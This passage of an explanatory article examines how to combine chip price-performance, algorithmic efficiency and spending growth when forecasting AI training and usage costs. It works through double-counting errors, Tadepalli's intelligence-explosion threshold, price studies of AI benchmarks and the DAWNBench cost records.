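Under this rule the calculation always counts as 100 FLOP, and skipping the zeros raises efficiency. Lu argues that if sparsity or shorter numbers changed the definition of compute, it would be hard to tell an engineering gain from a change in how compute is counted. The rule only works when the sparse model performs like the plain one, which developers have to check by training both, at least on a small scale.

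GPU kernels are the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Better kernels let the chip spend more of its time calculating, so a dollar buys more completed FLOP. But most published price-performance figures use a chip's top speed, and studies of algorithmic efficiency count the FLOP used in training, and kernels change neither. Hernandez and Brown list better kernels among the gains they left out. Multiplying the two standard measures therefore misses this improvement, even though it makes training cheaper. It would show up in what Lu calls utilisation, the model's actual FLOP per second divided by the chip's advertised maximum.

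A mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its parts idle for any one token, so it uses fewer FLOP than an ordinary model with the same number of weights, even on the same chips. But the idle parts still take up memory, and moving data between parts can leave chips waiting, so a dollar may buy slightly fewer completed FLOP. Lu would count token routing as an efficiency gain that leaves logical compute unchanged, whereas studies like Hernandez and Brown's would record a drop in the FLOP needed. Either method is consistent as long as it isn't combined with the other.

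Chinchilla rebalancing is the case furthest from Moore's Law, because it needs no new chip and no new network design. The developer only divides the same compute differently between the size of the model and the amount of training data. In a simplified version of the scaling law, with N for weights and D for data in arbitrary units:

avoidable loss = 1 ÷ N^(1/3) + 1 ÷ D^(1/3)

Training compute is proportional to N × D. A developer who chooses 64 units of weights and 8 of data gets an avoidable loss of 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75, using 512 units of compute. Reaching 0.75 takes the least compute when the two terms are equal, at 0.375 each, which requires about 19 units of weights and 19 of data. That uses about 360 units of compute, 30% less.

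## What happens to an AI forecast when chip and algorithm gains are merged?

A forecast that uses one rate for chips and algorithms together works as long as both keep improving at their past pace. It will be wrong if either slows, or if the forecaster counts algorithm gains twice by adding them to the combined rate. Either error can be large, because algorithms account for more of the combined rate than chips do in most estimates.

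### The combined rate

Suppose, for illustration, that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 24 months and that better algorithms halve the FLOP needed for a fixed result every 8 months. Since 1/24 + 1/8 = 1/6, the cost of the result halves every 6 months. Each year, better chips cut the cost by a factor of 1.41 and better algorithms by a factor of 2.83, for a combined factor of 4.

The newest estimates give nearly the same answer. Epoch AI puts the growth in AI chips' performance per dollar at 1.49× a year, and Tadepalli's pooled rate for algorithms is 0.92 log points a year. A rate in log points is the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so 0.92 means e^0.92 ≈ 2.5×. Adding ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40 for chips gives a total of 1.32 log points, or about 3.7× a year.

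Half of the weight in Tadepalli's pool goes to an estimate for running finished models. The other half is split equally among three estimates for training, of 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09 log points. The training estimates alone average 0.67, or about 1.9× a year. The table shows how much the combined rate depends on the choice of algorithm figure.

| Algorithm estimate | Chips | Algorithms | Combined | Cost halves every |
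|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 1.41× | 2.83× | 4× | 6 months |
| Tadepalli's pool | 1.49× | 2.5× | 3.7× | 6.3 months |
| Training estimates only | 1.49× | 1.9× | 2.9× | 7.8 months |
| Low end of Tadepalli's range | 1.49× | 1.5× | 2.3× | 10 months |
| High end of Tadepalli's range | 1.49× | 7.5× | 11× | 3.4 months |

### Counting algorithms twice

A reader may not realise that a "Moore's Law for AI" in which the cost of a fixed result halves every 6 months already includes both chip and algorithm gains. A reader who then adds a halving every 8 months for better algorithms counts those gains twice. The combined rate is 1/6 + 1/8 = 7/24 halvings a month, so the cost seems to halve every 3.4 months and to fall about 11-fold a year instead of 4-fold.

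The error from double-counting compounds each year. A model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $98,000 to train in five years at the correct rate, but about $540 at the double-counted rate.

### Writing off algorithms along with chips

A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake of reading that Moore's Law is ending and setting the combined rate to zero. This discards the whole 4-fold yearly gain, though the end of Moore's Law affects only the chips' 1.41-fold share. If chips stopped improving altogether, algorithms would still cut the cost 2.8-fold a year.

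| Forecast, in round numbers | Fall in cost per year | Fall over five years | Cost of the $100 million model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gains, counted once | 4× | 1,024× | $98,000 |
| Algorithms counted twice | 11× | 185,000× | $540 |
| Chips stop, algorithms continue | 2.8× | 181× | $550,000 |
| Combined rate set to zero | none | none | $100 million |

If Moore's Law ended, even the chips' share of the gains would probably not disappear all at once. People who announce its end usually mean that transistor density or cost per transistor has stopped improving, and cheaper transistors accounted for only about a quarter of the recent gain in Nvidia's performance per dollar. Removing that quarter would lower the chip rate from 1.49× to about 1.35× a year, and the combined rate from 3.7× to 3.4×.

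### Spending, chips and algorithms

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do also need a term for spending, because developers keep buying more compute. In an early example, Hernandez and Brown multiplied gains of 8× from chips, 37,500× from spending and using more chips at once, and 25× from algorithms to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold from 2012 to 2018.

Hernandez and Brown used an efficiency gain of 25× rather than their headline 44× because the network behind the 44× came out in 2019. They applied the estimate only to systems near the largest training runs of 2018, such as the game-playing programs AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, and called it more speculative than the rest of their paper. They thought 25× was probably too low, because efficiency in translation had improved much faster and because the first system to reach a new ability might need at least 100 times less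 compute than a scaled-up version of its predecessors. They declined to forecast whether any of the three trends would continue.

If chips had stopped improving in 2012, effective compute would still have grown about 940,000-fold. Merging chip and algorithm gains into one 200-fold term and then removing that term would have given an estimate of 37,500-fold, which is 25 times too low. With the chip gains that did occur, multiplying the merged term by 25 again would have counted the algorithm gains twice and given an estimate of 187.5 million-fold.

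A current version can use the same three terms. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5× a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives growth in FLOP per dollar of about 1.43× a year, close to the separate chip estimate of 1.49×.

| Term | Growth per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5× | 1.8 |
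| FLOP per dollar | 1.43× | 0.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Tadepalli's pool) | 2.5× | 1.3 |
| Effective compute | 12.5× | 3.6 |

If FLOP per dollar stopped improving and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow 8.8× a year. If only spending stopped rising, it would grow 3.6×. Spending also has the most obvious ceiling, since a $1 billion training run whose cost grew 3.5× a year would cost $525 billion after five years. Spending is still rising fast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Those figures can't directly replace the 3.5× because they cover all of the companies' compute, including what they use to serve customers.

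### Models with separate terms

Larger forecasting models take the same approach. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) summarizes their history. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimated future algorithmic progress, converted it into an equivalent increase in training compute, and reached a median date of 2050 for transformative AI. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE add a feedback loop. They split software and hardware research into many tasks, and AI automates more of them as effective compute grows. The share of automated tasks and the compute available to researchers determine how much research gets done. That research raises software efficiency, which the models multiply by training compute to get effective compute.

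Tadepalli's October 2026 model shows why the terms have to stay apart when AI does AI research. It concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. One condition for this is that:

efficiency returns = growth of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth of research effort > 1

If the ratio of efficiency growth to research effort growth is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles the work AI researchers can do on the same chips, which makes the next doubling possible. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows 0.92 log points a year and research staff at leading labs grow 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07, barely above 1.

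The 0.40 from cheaper chips doesn't belong in the calculation, because the scenario holds the stock of chips fixed. A forecaster who included it by using the combined rate of 1.32 would get 1.53, which looks comfortably above the threshold. The efficiency growth rate has a large effect on the forecast. In Tadepalli's simulations, where an explosion also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough, 49% of runs end in one. The share is 0% among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not a probability, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

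### If algorithms depend on compute

Separate terms can mislead too, if the forecaster assumes that one can change without affecting the other. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which take compute. After a short adjustment, the model gives:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth of experiment compute

λ measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If experiment compute and training compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

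Training compute currently grows 5× a year, and algorithms improve 2.5× a year. If compute growth halved in log terms, to about 2.2× a year, and algorithms kept their pace, effective compute would grow 5.6× a year. If algorithmic growth also halved, to about 1.6×, effective compute would grow only 3.5× a year. Over three years, the total growth would be 175× in the first case and 44× in the second. A stall in chips would cut compute growth from 5× to 3.5× a year. If slower compute growth also slowed algorithms, from 2.5× to about 2× a year, effective compute would grow 7.2× a year instead of 8.8×.

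Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. In their forecast, AI that can complete a month-long software task half the time arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. METR's measured horizons have since grown faster than the original rate of doubling every seven months, so both dates are probably too late, but a slowdown in compute would still cause a delay.

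There is little evidence that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether task length rises as a power of training compute when the methods stay the same, and found that it roughly did in two families of open models. They did not test whether progress in the methods themselves depends on compute, and they assume in their model that the kind of explosion Tadepalli studies cannot happen. Past data can hardly settle the question, because compute and algorithms have grown together throughout. Epoch AI leans towards a link in *AI in 2030*, calling algorithmic innovations "closely paired with compute scaling", but notes that capabilities could improve faster than it predicts if compute is not a bottleneck.

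Some forecasts merge chip gains, algorithm gains and spending into one trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues extended their scale of model ability in a straight line, at 0.55 units a year, for three years to October 2028. By their conversion formula, the extra 1.65 units would make the tasks that AI can complete about 440 times longer. They point out that the extrapolation ignores what drives the trend. According to Tadepalli, they attribute 0.30 units of the yearly gain to software and 0.27 to compute. If compute stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, three years would add 0.9 units, and the tasks would get only about 28 times longer. The gain would be smaller if software progress slowed as well.

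Algorithmic gains can also depend on compute if a method saves more in larger runs. This matters to anyone forecasting the cost of a small, fixed result. The 0.09 log points in Tadepalli's pool, or about 1.09× a year, come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and cover only gains that are the same at every scale. Combined with chip gains, they give a rate of 1.6× a year, of which chips supply about four-fifths. If chips stopped improving, a university that trains small models could therefore lose most of the gain.

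### What falling prices include

The best-known merged figures are prices for using AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. For example, the price of answering questions with 75% accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

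How fast the price of reaching a given score falls depends on how long ago a model first reached it. Prices fall by a factor of 75 a year at first and 4.7 a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology push the price down.

So a constant 13× a year is a poor forecast for any single result. Over five years it gives a 370,000-fold fall. If the rate slows evenly from 75× to 4.7× over two years and then stays there, the fall is about 36,000-fold. The constant-rate forecast of the fall is therefore too low for the first two years and ten times too high after five.

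Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as compute. If they are comparing growth rates, compute gets about 1.5× cheaper a year, which matches the estimate for AI chips. Dividing the 13× yearly fall in AI prices by the 1.49× for chips leaves a factor of about 8.7. Algorithms account for only part of that, because prices also depend on how fully a provider uses its chips, how much profit it takes, and whether investors are covering its losses. Nils Lehr raised the last point in a comment on the article and suggested that prices would fall less steeply if they included those losses.

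*The Price of Progress* goes further in separating these causes. It uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and focuses on models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should already have removed the profit from its price. If prices for all models fall faster than prices for open ones, the difference is a rough measure of shrinking margins.

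| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Shrinking margins (all ÷ open) | 1.15× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper chips | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Algorithms (open ÷ chips) | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The algorithm figures agree closely, although the total rates differ by a factor of two. But the 90% confidence interval for each algorithm figure is wide, from about 1.4× or 1.5× to 7× or 8× a year. Most of the difference between the two benchmarks seems to come from margins, which a merged rate would hide. "Algorithms" here also covers better data, small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, and any other saving that isn't a cheaper chip.

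The study's chip figure is a 30% yearly fall in cost, which means dividing by 1.43. But the title of the Epoch AI analysis it cites refers to a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar, which is only a 23% fall in cost. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave 3.5× for algorithms on GPQA Diamond.

An earlier Epoch AI series showed the price of reaching a fixed score falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* attributes its lower figures partly to measuring the price of the whole test instead of the price per token. Reasoning models produce many more tokens, so an answer can cost more even as the price per token falls. The price of running the best model available at each date rose 3- to 18-fold a year, so a company that always wants the best model can't use the fall in the price of a fixed score to plan its budget.

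These series measure the cost of running models, which can fall while the cost of training rises. A developer can train a small model for longer so that it matches a larger one and is cheaper to run. By an estimate that Tadepalli cites, spending 10 to 100 times as much on training can cut the compute for running a model tenfold. A price series would show this as a tenfold improvement, so anyone who used it to measure progress in training would mistake a rise in training cost for a fall.

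### DAWNBench

An early merged series did cover training. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* was a contest that ran until March 2020 and compared the time and cost of training and running networks across different chips, clouds and software. One task was to train an image-recognition network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet. These are some of the costs that Stanford DAWN listed for it:

| Date | Cost | Network and hardware |
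|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | $2,323.39 | ResNet-152 on four M60 GPUs |
| October 2017 | $1,112.64 | ResNet-152 on eight K80 GPUs |
| January 2018 | $358.22 | ResNet-50 on eight V100 GPUs |
| March 2018 | $82.07 | ResNet-50 on a Google Cloud TPU |
| September 2018 | $12.60 | ResNet-50 on a Google Cloud TPU |
| March 2020 | $7.43 | ResNet-50 on one Alibaba Cloud machine |

The 184-fold fall in cost that Hernandez and Brown quote is measured from the first row of the table to the fifth. They date the $12.60 entry to September 2017, but it is dated a year later in the table. The fall is only 88-fold if measured from the cheaper of the two October 2017 entries, both of which the organisers submitted.

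The two entries for TPUs, Google's own AI chips, allow a rough split of the fall in training cost. The March run took 12.4 hours at about $6.60 an hour, and the September run took 2.7 hours at about $4.60. The lower hourly price cut the cost by a factor of 1.4 and the shorter run cut it by a factor of 4.5, which together give the 6.5-fold fall in six months. The hourly price reflects Google's pricing decisions as well as its costs. The shorter run could come from better use of the chip, fewer FLOP or both, and the table doesn't separate them.

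The choice of cloud price can also change a result by itself. In April 2018, the fast.ai group trained a network to the target accuracy in three hours. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) gives the cost as $25, but the official table lists $72.40 for the same run because the organisers did not use the price the group had paid.

Progress then slowed sharply. From September 2018 to March 2020, the lowest listed cost fell only 1.7-fold, or about 1.4-fold a year. A forecast that extended the earlier 184-fold fall by another year would have put the cost of the training run at about seven cents.

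### When one rate is enough

A merged price series is best for forecasting what a buyer will pay for a fixed result. The buyer doesn't care whether the saving comes from a chip, an algorithm or a smaller profit margin, and estimating each part separately would only add errors.

Epoch AI has used falling prices in this way to argue that an expensive new ability may not stay expensive for long. Suppose AI can do a task for $1,000 but a business would pay only $10. The price has to fall 100-fold, which takes about 22 months at 13× a year, 13 months at 75×, and three years at 4.7×. For an ability that appeared recently, the faster rates are the better guide, at least at first.

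Even a buyer has to ask whether the causes of the past fall in price can continue. If a company spends $1 to answer a batch of questions and cuts its price from $5 to $1.25, the price falls fourfold without any change in technology. The company can't make another fourfold cut without selling at a loss, and a company that already sells at a loss may have to raise its price.
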